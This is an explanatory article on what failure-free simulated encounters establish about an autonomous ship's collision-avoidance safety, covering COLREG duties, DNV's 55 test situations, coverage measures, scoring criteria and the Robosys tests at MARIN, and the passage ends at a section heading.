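# What failure-free test encounters establish about the safety of an autonomous vessel

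## What it means to call a vessel safe towards other vessels

An autonomous vessel is a ship on which software does some or all of the crew's work, including keeping clear of other ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for such ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary for now, and IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030. Under the code, an autonomous ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. To meet this standard, a developer needs evidence that the vessel will not run into others. Much of that evidence comes from simulation, because staging near-collisions between real ships is slow, expensive and dangerous.

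Suppose a developer runs a prototype through 55 simulated encounters with other ships. None ends in a collision, and the developer now wants to call the vessel safe. The developer and prototype are invented, but the encounters are a real test set, which Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues describe in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding*. DNV offers the set free to anyone who builds or checks collision-avoidance software. DNV is a classification society, a company that sets technical rules for ships and inspects ships against them.

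Fifty-five is a lot by the field's standards. Porres, Azimi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms*, reviewed ten years of published navigation algorithms and found that most researchers had tested theirs in simulation, often on only a few hand-designed scenarios. Burmeister and Constapel (2021), in *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea*, reviewed 48 publications and found no internationally agreed way to validate such software. Fourteen of the papers tested against one other ship at a time. The invented developer has therefore been more careful than many real ones, so it is easy to understand the wish to say "safe".

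### What happens in an encounter

The vessel under test is the own ship, and any vessel it meets is a target ship. An encounter is a meeting that would lead to a collision or near miss if nobody manoeuvred. For example, the own ship heads north at 10 knots, and a target ship starts three nautical miles to the east and three to the north, heading west at the same speed. Both reach the same spot after 18 minutes. The closest point of approach is the smallest distance between two ships during an encounter, and the moment it occurs. Here it is zero, at 18 minutes. If the target ship started one mile further south and both ships held their courses, they would pass about 0.7 miles apart after 15 minutes. In the colliding version, the target ship stays 45 degrees off the own ship's starboard (right-hand) bow throughout the approach, and navigators treat an unchanging bearing as the classic sign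 of danger.

A collision avoidance system is software that detects danger and selects a manoeuvre. Radar and AIS, the radio system over which ships broadcast their identity and position, supply the data on other ships. Most of the methods that Burmeister and Constapel reviewed then calculate the closest point of approach. When the predicted distance at that point and the time remaining until it both fall below a threshold, the software works out a new route or sends a command to the helm.

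In a simulated run, this software steers a mathematical model of the own ship. In the setup that Pedersen and colleagues propose, a program called the test manager starts each encounter. The target ships are also models, and they may follow the traffic rules fully, partly or not at all. An evaluator program then scores the own ship's conduct, and a log records every run so that testers can repeat it. An encounter can be run only once the positions, courses, speeds, weather and how the target ship will behave are all fixed, and it is then called a test scenario.

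The traffic rules are the COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which bind all ships. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), an edition from the United States ocean agency, contains the full text. For powered vessels in sight of one another, the main duties come to this:

- Rule 2: follow the rules and the ordinary practice of seamen, and depart from the rules where immediate danger makes that necessary.
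- Rule 8: act in ample time, make the change of course or speed large enough for the other ship to notice, and pass at a safe distance.
- Rule 13: a vessel that overtakes another keeps out of her way until past and clear.
- Rule 14: two vessels that meet head-on each turn to starboard and pass port side to port side.
- Rule 15: when two vessels cross, the one that has the other on her starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead.
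- Rule 16: the vessel that must give way does so early and substantially.
- Rule 17: the other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, keeps her course and speed. She may act once the first is plainly failing to give way, and must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone.

In the example above, the own ship has the target ship to starboard, so it gives way, for instance by turning to starboard and passing behind. If the target ship had come from port, the own ship would have had to keep its course and speed, and the difficulty would have been timing. Burmeister and Constapel found that most algorithms cover only the early part of an encounter and leave out the last-minute manoeuvres that Rule 17 first permits and then requires. The duties can also conflict. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues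 (2025) simulate an own ship that meets one vessel head-on while a second crosses from port. The own ship must turn to starboard for the first vessel and hold its course for the second. The COLREG describe meetings between two ships and leave such combinations to judgement.

### Four claims

The developer could mean at least four things by a good result, each promising more than the one before:

1. The prototype behaved acceptably in these 55 runs.
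2. The prototype handles encounters of these kinds.
3. In stated operating conditions, the probability that an encounter ends in a collision is below a stated number.
4. The prototype is safe.

Claim 1 describes past events, and anyone can check it against the log once "acceptably" is defined. The developer has not shown even this much, because a run without a collision can still be unacceptable. If the own ship turned across the target ship's bow and missed her by 30 metres, there would be no collision, but the own ship would have broken Rule 15 and, on any sensible reading of "safe distance", Rule 8 as well.

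Claim 2 generalises beyond the 55 runs. "Crossing from starboard" covers every combination of speed, angle and distance that fits the description, and the runs include only a handful of them. Pedersen and colleagues warn that small variations in speed, course or position may completely change what an automated navigation system does. Their warning concerns an older test set with fixed starting values, but it applies to any fixed list of tests. To address the problem, they supply a program that generates variants.

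Claim 3 adds the operating conditions, which are the waters, traffic, weather and speeds for which the developer means the vessel to be used. The new code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), has a similar concept called the "operational envelope", which describes the ship's capabilities and limitations, including its area, the traffic there and the environmental limits. The collision probability per encounter also depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of encounter occurs in those conditions. The same software can have a low collision probability on an open-sea route and a high one in a strait full of ferries.

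Because such a probability is an average, a vessel could collide every time in one of the 55 standard situations and still stay below the limit, provided that situation almost never arises where she sails. The four claims therefore can't be ranked so that each implies the next. A low overall collision rate is weak evidence about any particular kind of encounter, so a claim about encounters with ferries needs evidence from those encounters.

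Calling a vessel safe also involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Under the code, the standard of comparison is a conventional ship, but Pedersen and colleagues concede that turning this expectation into tangible requirements is not straightforward. It requires finding out how often crewed ships fail in comparable encounters, then deciding whether matching that rate is good enough. A ship can also be unsafe because of groundings, fires or lost radio links, and passing any number of encounters with other vessels gives no evidence about these risks.

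### Testing and verification

Computer scientists have a compact way to state the difference between trying some cases and covering all of them. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, who use machine learning to hunt for encounters that defeat a ship's collision avoidance system, take their definitions from earlier work by Kapinski and colleagues. Let M be a model of the system, P the set of all parameter values and I the set of all inputs. Let Ψ be a property that the system must have, for example that the two ships never come closer than 500 metres. Write Φ(M, p, i) for the behaviour of the model with one parameter value p and one input i, and read ⊨ as "satisfies". Then:

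Testing: Φ(M, P′, I′) ⊨ Ψ, where P′ and I′ are finite selections from P and I.

Verification: Φ(M, P, I) ⊨ Ψ.

For the prototype, conditions such as starting positions, speeds and wind would belong to P, and whatever changes during the run, such as the target ship's movements and the sensor readings, would belong to I. The 55 runs are a small selection of the possible scenarios. If a tester describes one target ship by its bearing to the nearest degree, its speed in 20 steps and the time to the meeting point in 10 steps, there are already 72,000 scenarios. A second target ship described the same way raises the count past five billion, before any wind, current or unexpected turn is included.

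One failing pair of p and i proves the verification statement false, but passing pairs prove it true only if they cover every combination of p in P and i in I. Most of the algorithms that Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) review in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* therefore search for a single counterexample to a safety property, which states that some bad event will never occur.

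Given a complete mathematical model, formal verification can prove that a system has no failures, but it has to consider every possible execution and scales badly. A ship's navigation system mixes continuous motion with discrete software, often from several suppliers who keep their code secret. Sitorus and colleagues therefore treat such systems as black boxes, which testers can run but not look inside, and accept that simulation covers only part of what could happen.

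The vocabulary is less consistent outside this literature. IMO's code defines verification as "testing and evaluation" to prove that a ship and its systems meet the technical requirements at a particular stage of development, and validation as testing and evaluation to prove that they are effective, dependable and safe in real-world operations. A finite series of runs can count as verification in IMO's sense but falls far short of it in the formal sense. If a developer's brochure describes the prototype as "verified", a port official and a computer scientist may reasonably understand the word differently.

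"Safe" also has a looser technical usage, close to what the developer hopes to say. After their strict definitions, Sitorus and colleagues write that a system counts as safe once a "finite exploration" has found no failure, or once its estimated failure probability is below a tolerable limit. They are summarising Corso and colleagues, who wrote "adequate" rather than "finite". The difference matters because even one run is a finite exploration, while the dispute is whether fifty-five runs are an adequate one. Corso and colleagues add that confidence grows as further sampling finds no failure, which is a much weaker claim than that the system is safe. Sitorus and colleagues also state that a search for failures does not formally prove correctness.

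### From 55 passes to a collision rate

Claim 1 does not entail claim 3. Suppose two prototypes, A and B, behave identically and pass in all 55 runs, but a software defect makes B lose track of any crossing target ship whose speed lies in a certain narrow band. None of the 55 runs uses a speed in that band. In the intended waters, one encounter in 200 involves such a ship, and B collides every time, while A never collides. Anything that follows from the test record alone must be true of both prototypes, since they have the same record. But if the stated limit is one collision in 10,000 encounters, A meets it and B's collision rate is fifty times the limit, so the record does not entail that a vessel meets the limit. The same would be true of 55,000 passes, though a defect like B's would be less likely to go undetected.

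To infer the rate from the record, the developer has to add and defend five premises: the test encounters represent those in service, the pass mark is sound, there are enough runs, the simulator is valid, and the software has not changed. Even then, the developer can reach the conclusion only with some level of confidence, never with certainty.

The test encounters must resemble those the vessel will meet, in roughly the same proportions, or the calculation must correct for the difference. DNV's researchers wanted realistic situations, but they also chose them so that each relevant rule would apply, so the set is not a representative sample of traffic. Pedersen and colleagues offer the set for rapid "pre-screening", a check that basic functions work, and think that a proper examination needs a much larger one. They also expect a long tail of rare situations, some of which might first occur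 after 100 or even 1,000 years of operation.

The acceptance criterion, the rule that decides whether a run counts as passed, cannot be taken directly from the COLREG. Pedersen and colleagues (2025) point out that "ample time" and "safe distance" come without numbers, and that two earlier schemes graded encounters from 0 to 1 without setting the score at which conduct becomes acceptable. Even for a claim only about collisions, requiring only that the hulls do not touch credits the own ship with collisions that another ship avoided. If the simulated target ships always follow the rules, one of them may have taken the avoiding action, which a less attentive ship in real traffic would not take.

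The number of test runs matters because a vessel that collides in one of every hundred encounters on average would still be more likely than not to complete 55 independent encounters without a collision.

A simulated run is evidence about safety at sea only so far as the modelled ships, sensors and weather behave like real ones. Position data is an obvious weak point, since a simulator has the exact position of every ship and a real radar does not. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that adds noise and other disturbances to the true positions before the collision avoidance system receives them. If the developer's simulator skips that step, the prototype passed its 55 tests with more accurate position data than it will have at sea. Burmeister and Constapel found that most researchers used their own simulation environments, which they often described only in outline. Pedersen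 and colleagues, who favour simulation for its scale, still consider trials with physical ships necessary to check its results.

The formal statement assumes unchanged software, because the passes were recorded for one particular system M. If the software changes, M is a different system and has no test record until somebody repeats the runs. In its code, IMO recommends an additional survey of the ship after software updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of any system on board. The premise can also fail before the vessel leaves the laboratory. Under DNV's procedure, software that fails any of the 55 situations is updated and then tested on the same set again. A developer who keeps repeating this procedure will finish with 55 passes almost regardless of how the prototype behaves in other situations, because the updates removed failures in those 55.

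## Choosing the encounters to test

What 55 passes indicate about other encounters depends on how the testers chose the 55. Testers can write encounters by hand from the COLREGs, extract them from recorded traffic, draw them at random, or spread them evenly over the range of possible parameter values.

Porres and colleagues based their finding about small, hand-made test sets on 132 papers from 2010 to 2020, selected from 427 search results. In 86 of these, the researchers tested their algorithm in simulation on 1 to 12 scenarios. Three more used a real boat or a model boat, and the other 43 reported no testing. 82% of the studies had only one target ship, and only 48% set out to follow the COLREG. Larger test sets have since become easy to obtain.

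### Cases written from the rules

The best-known hand-made set comes from Imazu's 1987 doctoral thesis. It has 22 basic situations, four with one target ship, seven with two and eleven with three. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) reprints the starting values. If the own ship starts six units of distance south of a meeting point and heads north, each target ship steers straight for that point from six units away, or from 4.2 units if it is a slower ship dead ahead.

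All the ships therefore arrive at the same place at the same time, which Pedersen and colleagues consider unlikely in real traffic. Lee and colleagues found that no target ship overtakes the own ship or approaches it from astern in any of the 22 situations. Software that ignored everything behind it could, in principle, handle the whole set. Lee and colleagues suspect that the set was built on the assumption that target ships will give way when the rules require it, in which case a ship coming up from behind poses no problem.

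DNV's set is also hand-made, but its makers worked through the rules more systematically. They sort each meeting with a target ship into one of five types: head-on, crossing with the own ship giving way, crossing with the own ship standing on, overtaking, and being overtaken. They start from the relative bearing, the angle measured clockwise from the own ship's bow to the target ship. Under Rule 13, a vessel is overtaking if she comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out to the side), which puts the boundaries of the own ship's stern sector at 112.5 and 247.5 degrees.

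The COLREG give no number for the remaining boundaries, and Pedersen and colleagues made them adjustable. Their defaults are 5 degrees for head-on meetings, 5 degrees for the angle that separates a crossing from neighbouring encounter types, and 67.5 degrees for what Rule 13 calls "coming up with" another vessel. Lee and colleagues use 11.25 degrees on either side of the bow for head-on meetings. A target ship 8 degrees off the bow can count as head-on under Lee's limit and as crossing under Pedersen's default, so two developers who both report passing every head-on case may have tested different sets of encounters.

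To place a target ship, the tester calculates backwards from the meeting:

1. Fix the own ship's starting position, course and speed, and the time until the meeting. This gives the meeting point, at a distance r from the start.
2. Choose the relative bearing β of the target ship and its speed as a multiple k of the own ship's speed.
3. Draw a line from the own ship's start at the angle β. The target ship starts on this line, at the distance s from which it needs exactly the same time to reach the meeting point.

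By trigonometry, s = r × (cos β ± √(k² − sin² β)). Take the earlier example of an own ship that sails north at 10 knots for 18 minutes, so that r is 3 miles. With β = 45 degrees and k = 1, s comes to 4.24 miles, which is the target ship three miles east and three miles north. (The minus sign gives zero, with both ships starting in the same place.)

If the target ship makes 8 knots instead, the formula has two useful solutions, 3.24 miles and 1.00 mile. From the farther start, the target ship crosses from starboard and the own ship must give way under Rule 15. From the nearer start, the ships head in similar directions and the own ship is overtaking, so Rule 13 applies. Below about 7.1 knots there is no solution, because at that bearing the target ship can't reach the meeting point in time. A bearing and a speed ratio therefore do not always determine the type of encounter, and DNV's program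 checks that the encounter it has produced is the type the user requested.

Pedersen and colleagues based their selection on past traffic situations, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. Each situation had to be realistic and likely to occur, and the set had to include meetings with one ship and with several. There are 55 situations because the five encounter types, with repeats allowed, give 5 situations with one target ship, 15 with two and 35 with three. The paper prints the values for the 20 situations with one or two target ships, and the three-ship situations follow the same pattern. Each combination of types appears once, with a single bearing, speed and meeting time for each target ship. The meeting times differ within a situation, which avoids Imazu's simultaneous arrivals. In one situation, for example, a crossing ship is due after 10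 minutes and a head-on ship after 20.

DNV's researchers supply the Ship Traffic Generator to create the much larger set of encounters that should follow a pre-screening with these 55. The user enters the own ship's position, course and speed, and the number and types of encounters. The program picks a meeting time between 10 and 20 minutes ahead and draws a circle around the place where the own ship will then be. It puts the target ship's future position somewhere inside the circle, so that some encounters are near misses, and then finds a bearing, speed and starting position that fit. It can produce as many variants as the tester wants.

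The 55 situations concern powered vessels in sight of one another, so they leave out fog, for which the COLREG have a separate rule. Other sets are broader, such as the AMC Test proposed by Bonser of the Australian Maritime College, which has 80 simulator scenarios with sections for restricted visibility, coastal waters and complex navigation.

A starting layout also does not specify what the target ships do next. Suppose each may follow the rules, follow them partly or ignore them. Testing every combination of these behaviours takes 15 runs for DNV's 5 single-ship situations, 135 for the 15 pairs and 945 for the 35 triples, or 1,095 in all. A developer who reports 55 passes has probably run each situation with only one behaviour, and the report should state which one.

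### Encounters from recorded traffic

AIS recordings show how real ships met, so testers who use them depend less on a designer's imagination. But Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026) point out in *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* that near misses and other high-risk meetings are rare in these recordings.

Frey, Kargén and Varró (2025), in *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, counted the multi-vessel scenes in CommonOcean, a public benchmark that other researchers extracted from AIS data off the United States and the Middle East. They found 3,222 scenes with two vessels, 72 with three, 4 with four and none with more. The COLREG covered the situation in 30.8% of the two-vessel scenes and in none of the larger ones. When they generated scenes with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate layouts over many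 rounds, the COLREG covered 94.4% of the two-vessel scenes and 68.1% of the six-vessel scenes. They concluded that AIS data are insufficient for testing encounters with several ships. That conclusion fits the benchmark they examined, though recordings from a busier strait might contain more such encounters.

Sun and colleagues try to generate the missing encounters. They trained a neural network on a year of AIS tracks from the Singapore Strait to produce realistic variations of single ships' tracks. They then pair two tracks, shift one in time so that the ships arrive together, and keep the pair if the ships come close enough and the encounter is of the intended type. The motion resembles that of real ships, but the tester's time shifts and distance thresholds determine how many dangerous encounters the set contains, so the set can't be used to estimate how often such encounters happen.

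Recorded tracks have two other weaknesses. First, some vessels are missing because small recreational boats need not carry AIS and some ships switch it off, as Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues observe in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (2022). Second, a recorded track includes the crew's response to the other ship's movements. If a tester replaces the other ship with the prototype and replays the track, the target ship will try to avoid a manoeuvre that the prototype never made, or fail to react to one that it did.

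Accident records supply cases known to be hard. Lee and colleagues used AIS tracks and investigation reports to reconstruct 19 collisions in South Korean waters between 2019 and 2023, 12 in open sea and 7 in port. They also treated each of the other ships involved as own ship, which brought the total to 49 scenarios. These include conditions that scenario sets based on the rules usually omit, such as a current of 4.5 knots, port speed limits and courses that change so often that a crossing turns into something else before the collision. The selection left out accidents involving fishing boats, pleasure craft and ships at anchor, so a prototype that passes all 49 has avoided some real crews' mistakes in a simulator but has not been shown to handle encounters with those vessels.

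### Random and evenly spread scenarios

A random generator picks each starting value at random from a stated range. It can produce any situation within those ranges, including ones that no designer would think of. Lee and colleagues object that such scenarios are unrealistic, and a generator that treats all speeds and courses as equally likely will produce many encounters that do not occur on any shipping route.

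Random sampling also becomes inefficient when several ships must be on collision courses at once. Frey and colleagues tried rejection sampling, in which the program draws layouts at random and discards those that fail the conditions. It succeeded every time with two or three vessels, in 9.4% of attempts with four, and never within the time limit with five or six. The genetic algorithm succeeded every time, typically within eight seconds even for six vessels.

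Random points also tend to clump and leave gaps. A Sobol sequence, a list of points that a formula spaces evenly over a range, reduces the clumping. Bolbot and colleagues used one to generate 10,000 scenarios in which a 75-metre cargo ship off Norway meets a high-speed craft and a sailing boat. Eighteen values described each scenario, including positions, speeds, courses, wind, waves and current. They discarded the scenarios without danger, which left 1,810. They gave each remaining scenario six risk numbers, based on how close the ships would come and how soon, how much room the own ship had to manoeuvre, and the weather. A clustering algorithm sorted the scenarios into 62 groups with similar numbers, and the riskiest scenario in each group became a test.

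This cuts 10,000 scenarios to 62, but it relies on a strong assumption, which the researchers state openly, that a system that passes the riskiest scenario in a group will pass the rest. They calculated the risk from the geometry and the weather, without considering the software. Pedersen and colleagues warn that software may fail in situations that human navigators find easy. Prototype B in the previous section, which loses track of crossing ships in a narrow speed band, would pass the riskiest crossing in a group if that ship's speed fell outside the band, even if it failed others. The best number of groups also varied with the number of scenarios. It was 79 for 2,000 scenarios, 97 for 5,000 and 62 for 10,000. Bolbot and colleagues interpret these figures as a trend towards convergence, but they would need larger samples to show it.

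### How much a test set covers

The earlier count of 72,000 scenarios for one target ship included ten possible times to the meeting point. Even with that time fixed and the weather ignored, the numbers soon become unmanageable. Divide the target ship's bearing into 360 steps of one degree and its speed into 20 steps, and give the own ship 20 speeds as well:

| Target ships | Settings of the target ships | Combined with 20 own-ship speeds |
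|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200 | 144,000 |
| 2 | 51.8 million | 1.04 billion |
| 3 | 373 billion | 7.5 trillion |

At one run per second, a computer would need about 237,000 years to simulate the last figure's worth of scenarios. The figure is somewhat too high, because swapping two target ships gives the same scenario and some bearings and speeds can't produce a meeting. Removing the duplicates would still leave more than a trillion scenarios.

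Spacing scenarios evenly still leaves wide gaps between them. Bolbot and colleagues described each scenario with 18 values and measured the average gap between neighbouring scenarios as a share of each value's range. The gap was 18% with 10,000 scenarios and 12% with 10 million, so a thousand times as many scenarios reduced it by only a third.

Testers cannot run every possible encounter, so they report coverage, which is the share of something countable that their tests have reached and therefore depends on what they count.

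Class coverage is the share of possible encounter classes that have at least one test. Frey and colleagues define a class by which ships meet and in which roles, regardless of exact positions, and use a solver to list every possible class. Both of their generators reached a smaller share of the classes as the number of vessels grew. By contrast, DNV's 55 situations include every combination of its five types for up to three target ships. Class coverage ignores differences within a class, so prototypes A and B would both have 100% coverage.

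Pair coverage is the share of all pairs of values, taken from two different parameters, that occur together in at least one test, such as a target ship bearing of 40 degrees and an own-ship speed of 12 knots. For three target ships in the table above, full pair coverage needs at least 360 × 360 = 129,600 scenarios, because each pair of bearings needs its own scenario. That is feasible in simulation, but tests with full pair coverage can still miss a failure that occurs only when two bearings and a particular own-ship speed coincide.

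Traffic-weighted coverage is the share of encounters expected in service that belong to a class with at least one test. It requires the operational profile, which ties the test set to particular waters. A test set with 99% coverage omits the classes that make up the other 1% of encounters, and the software may handle those worst. Like class coverage, it counts a whole class as covered after one test.

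### Chosen sets and random samples

Estimating the failure rate in service requires encounters drawn at random from real traffic, or drawn with known probabilities that the calculation can correct for. DNV's 55 situations were not drawn in either way. The set includes each combination of types once, however rare at sea, and 35 of the 55 situations have three target ships, while 4 of the 3,298 scenes in the CommonOcean data had that many.

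The mismatch can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose one system fails all 35 three-ship situations and passes the other 20, a pass rate of 36%, while a second fails only the plain head-on meeting and passes 54 of 55, or 98%. If each system behaves the same way in every encounter of a given type, three-ship encounters are as rare in the traffic as in CommonOcean, and one encounter in five is a plain head-on meeting, the first system would fail about once in 800 encounters and the second once in five.

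Knowing the true traffic shares would not make the calculation valid, because DNV's set has only one fixed example of each combination. A pass on that example gives no estimate of the fraction of similar encounters that the system would fail. To estimate that fraction, the tester would have to draw several examples at random within each class.

Software testers have long argued over a related choice. In partition testing, they divide all possible inputs into classes and run some tests from each. In random testing, they draw inputs as they would occur in service. Let pᵢ be the share of class i in service, θᵢ the fraction of that class in which the system fails, n the number of runs, and nᵢ the number of runs drawn at random from class i. The probability of seeing at least one failure is then:

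Random testing: 1 − (1 − Σ pᵢθᵢ)ⁿ

Partition testing: 1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

Suppose there are ten classes of encounter. One makes up 91% of the traffic and the other nine make up 1% each. The tester has 50 runs, and partition testing gives five to each class. The outcome depends on where the defect is:

| Defect | Failures in service | Found by 50 random runs | Found by 5 runs per class |
|---|---|---|---|
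| 30% of one rare class | 0.3% of encounters | 14% | 83% |
| 2% of the common class | 1.8% of encounters | 60% | 10% |

Partition testing is far better at finding the first defect because it gives a rare class as many runs as the common one. It usually misses the second defect, which would cause six times as many failures at sea. A tester who suspects a defect in a particular class, perhaps because the rules conflict there, has good reason to give that class extra runs. Without such a suspicion, giving every class the same number of runs can work less well than choosing encounters at random.

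Allocating runs in proportion to traffic avoids this. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, it never gives a lower chance of finding a failure than random testing, but the gain is often small. With 100 runs, one would go to the rare class, and the chance of finding its defect would be 30%, compared with 26% for random runs. With 50 runs, the rare class's share would be half a run, which can't be allocated.

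A chosen set of encounters is still useful. If the prototype passes DNV's simple crossing situation, its software can detect a ship to starboard, recognise the duty to give way and carry out a manoeuvre, at least with those starting values. If it passes the scenarios built from Korean collisions, it has handled circumstances in which real crews failed. A failure in either set would immediately reveal a defect.

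Fixed tests are also good at catching regressions, faults that an update introduces into something that used to work. Because the starting values never change, a different result points to the software. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* recommends a core set of test cases for this purpose, with scores that can be compared between versions. It sets no score above which a vessel is safe to operate and leaves that question to later work.

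### The Robosys tests at MARIN

A recent campaign combined most of these methods. Robosys Automation, which develops navigation software, ran its VOYAGER AI system through DNV's 55 situations in a simulator at MARIN, the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software*, published in October 2026, reports that the tests also included dense traffic derived from AIS data, fishing vessels, near-shore navigation, random encounters and cases written by experts. Adding these was sound practice because they cover situations that the 55 leave out.

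Few details of the results have been published. According to MarineLink, MARIN obtained performance scores for safe, predictable and COLREG-compliant decisions, but the article does not give the scores, the number of runs or the pass mark, or state whether the system passed all 55 situations. The headline describes Robosys as validating its software, while the text presents MARIN's testbed as something that will be able to validate such systems "once mature".

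MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (May 2026) calls the testbed a proof of concept. MARIN spent a year and a half on it for Singapore's defence technology agency and COMMIT. It scored two unnamed collision avoidance systems for safety, COLREG compliance and operational performance, partly to find out whether the scores were specific and explainable enough. The page contains no scores, and as of early December 2026 MARIN does not appear to have published any.

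The two organisations have also worked together since 2018, including on the project that led to trials in the North Sea. Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reports that in 2020 MARIN adopted an earlier Robosys product, Voyager 100, as the benchmark for its testing of autonomous navigation. This history is relevant to MarineLink's description of the assessment as "independent", though it doesn't discredit the assessment. The public record shows only that VOYAGER AI took part in simulated encounters of these kinds. Establishing even that it behaved acceptably in all of them would require the scores and the rule MARIN used to score each run.

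## Judging each run: acceptable conduct and avoided collision

Before scoring a log, the tester has to turn the open-ended phrases of the COLREG into an acceptance criterion with three figures: how early the own ship must act, how far it must turn for the change to be "readily apparent" (Rule 8), and how close it may come to the other vessel.

*Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) reports that under case law a turn must be at least 35 degrees to be readily apparent, while common practice often calls for at least 30. How early, and at what distance, a ship must turn depends on its size and speed. Salter's *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* describes how a master mariner explained the COLREG to the programmers of MAXCMAS, a British collision avoidance system. Salter assumes that a ship needs five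 ship lengths to make an emergency turn through 90 degrees. A 35-metre ferry at 22 knots covers that distance in 16 seconds, but a 215-metre bulk carrier at 16 knots needs more than two minutes. Salter thinks most officers on ships about 200 metres long would act much sooner, altering course at least 12 minutes before the closest point of approach.

### Penalty scores

Woerner and colleagues use the ships' recorded tracks to score each encounter separately for safety and for compliance with the applicable rule. They object to counting only collisions, because a ship's officers already treat a close pass as risky. Their safety score therefore compares the distance at the closest point of approach with four thresholds: a preferred distance, a minimum acceptable distance, a near miss and a collision. The score is 100% at the preferred distance or beyond and zero at the collision distance. The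 evaluator chooses the thresholds and the scores for distances in between.

Take the crossing from the first section, in which both ships make 10 knots, the target ship comes from starboard, and they would collide after 18 minutes. Suppose the own ship holds its course for six minutes, until the ships are 2.83 miles apart, and then turns 20 degrees to starboard. The target ship carries on. Because the speeds are equal, the closest distance is the range at the turn multiplied by the sine of half the turn:

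2.83 × sin 10° = 0.49 miles

The own ship passes behind the target ship at a distance of 0.49 miles. Suppose the tester scores a passing distance of 0.05 miles as a collision (0%), 0.2 miles as a near miss (30%), 0.5 miles as the minimum distance (70%) and 1 mile as the preferred distance (100%). Linear interpolation between these points gives a safety score of 30 + 40 × (0.49 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 69%.

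Passing half a mile ahead of a ship is more dangerous than passing half a mile behind it, so the evaluator may add a factor for the angles at which the ships pass. At the closest point, the target ship lies 55 degrees off the own ship's port bow. If angles beyond 80 degrees count as fully safe, the factor is (1 − cos 55°) / (1 − cos 80°) = 0.52. The factor from the target ship's view is 1, because the own ship is well behind its beam. Woerner and colleagues offer several ways to combine distance and angle. Multiplying them gives this run 36%, while treating a good angle as a bonus of at most 20% gives it 76%. With a pass mark of 70%, the run would pass under the bonus formula but fail under multiplication or on distance alone.

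The evaluator calculates the rule score by deducting penalties from a full mark. The penalty for late action grows with the share of the detection range that the own ship uses up before it manoeuvres. Here the own ship detected the target ship at 4.24 miles and turned at 2.83, using up a third of that range. If the tester sets the maximum deduction at 30%, the run loses 10%. A give-way ship's rule score also depends on its safety score, because Rule 16 includes a duty to keep well clear, so a close pass lowers both.

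The default settings let a ship turn much less than the 30 degrees they ask for without losing any of its score. They deduct up to 50% for a smaller turn, which makes 17% for a turn of 20 degrees, but another default waives this penalty if it is below 30%. Taken as printed, the procedure therefore penalizes only turns of 12 degrees or less. A ship that keeps its speed and turns 12.5 degrees loses nothing, while one that turns 11.5 degrees loses about 65% of its score, because the missing change of speed then counts against it too. Quoting only the 30-degree figure would mislead readers about what the software had to do.

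Woerner and colleagues let whoever certifies the ship set the pass mark. They complain that many researchers call their software COLREG-compliant without stating which rules it follows or how fully. They divide the regulations into eleven categories so that developers can name the part they tested. One category consists of Rules 13 to 17, which cover the encounters in DNV's 55 situations.

### Formulas in signal temporal logic

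Signal temporal logic is a language for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as the distance between two ships. Its formulas use G for "always" and F for "eventually", each with an optional time window, along with ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if … then". Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, write the duty to give way in this form:

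G ( lasting encounter ⇒ F[tₚ, tₚ + tₘ] manoeuvre ∧ F[tₚ, tₚ + 2tₘ] ¬ collision course )

Whenever an encounter that obliges the own ship to give way lasts for a time tₚ, the own ship must make the required turn within a further tₘ. It must also be off the collision course within 2tₘ. The paper's term for this last condition is "velocity obstacle". The tester chooses tₚ and tₘ.

The robustness of a log is the margin by which it satisfies or violates such a formula. It is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. "Always" takes the lowest margin in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of its two parts' margins, and "not" reverses the sign. Pedersen and colleagues scale every margin to lie between −1 and 1 so that margins in degrees and miles can be compared. Testers can also use the margins to choose the next scenario to run.

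To score the invented crossing, suppose the tester wants a turn of at least 15 degrees in the first 8 minutes and a distance of at least half a mile throughout a 30-minute run:

crossing ⇒ F[0, 8] (turn ≥ 15°) ∧ G[0, 30] (distance ≥ 0.5 miles)

- Turn: (20 − 15) / 15 = +0.33
- Distance: (0.49 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.02
- Both together: the lower value, −0.02

The run fails by about 16 metres. A weighted penalty score would let the generous turn offset the shortfall, but this formula does not. That strictness suits a safety requirement, but it also makes the result very sensitive to the half-mile figure.

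An "if … then" formula holds whenever the "if" part is false. Müller and colleagues call such a pass vacuous. If the prototype slows down so early that no crossing ever develops, the log satisfies the crossing rule only because the rule never applied. Slowing down may have been sensible, but the run gives no information about how the software gives way. A developer who reports 55 passes should therefore also report how many runs each rule applied in.

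### The Rule 17 problem

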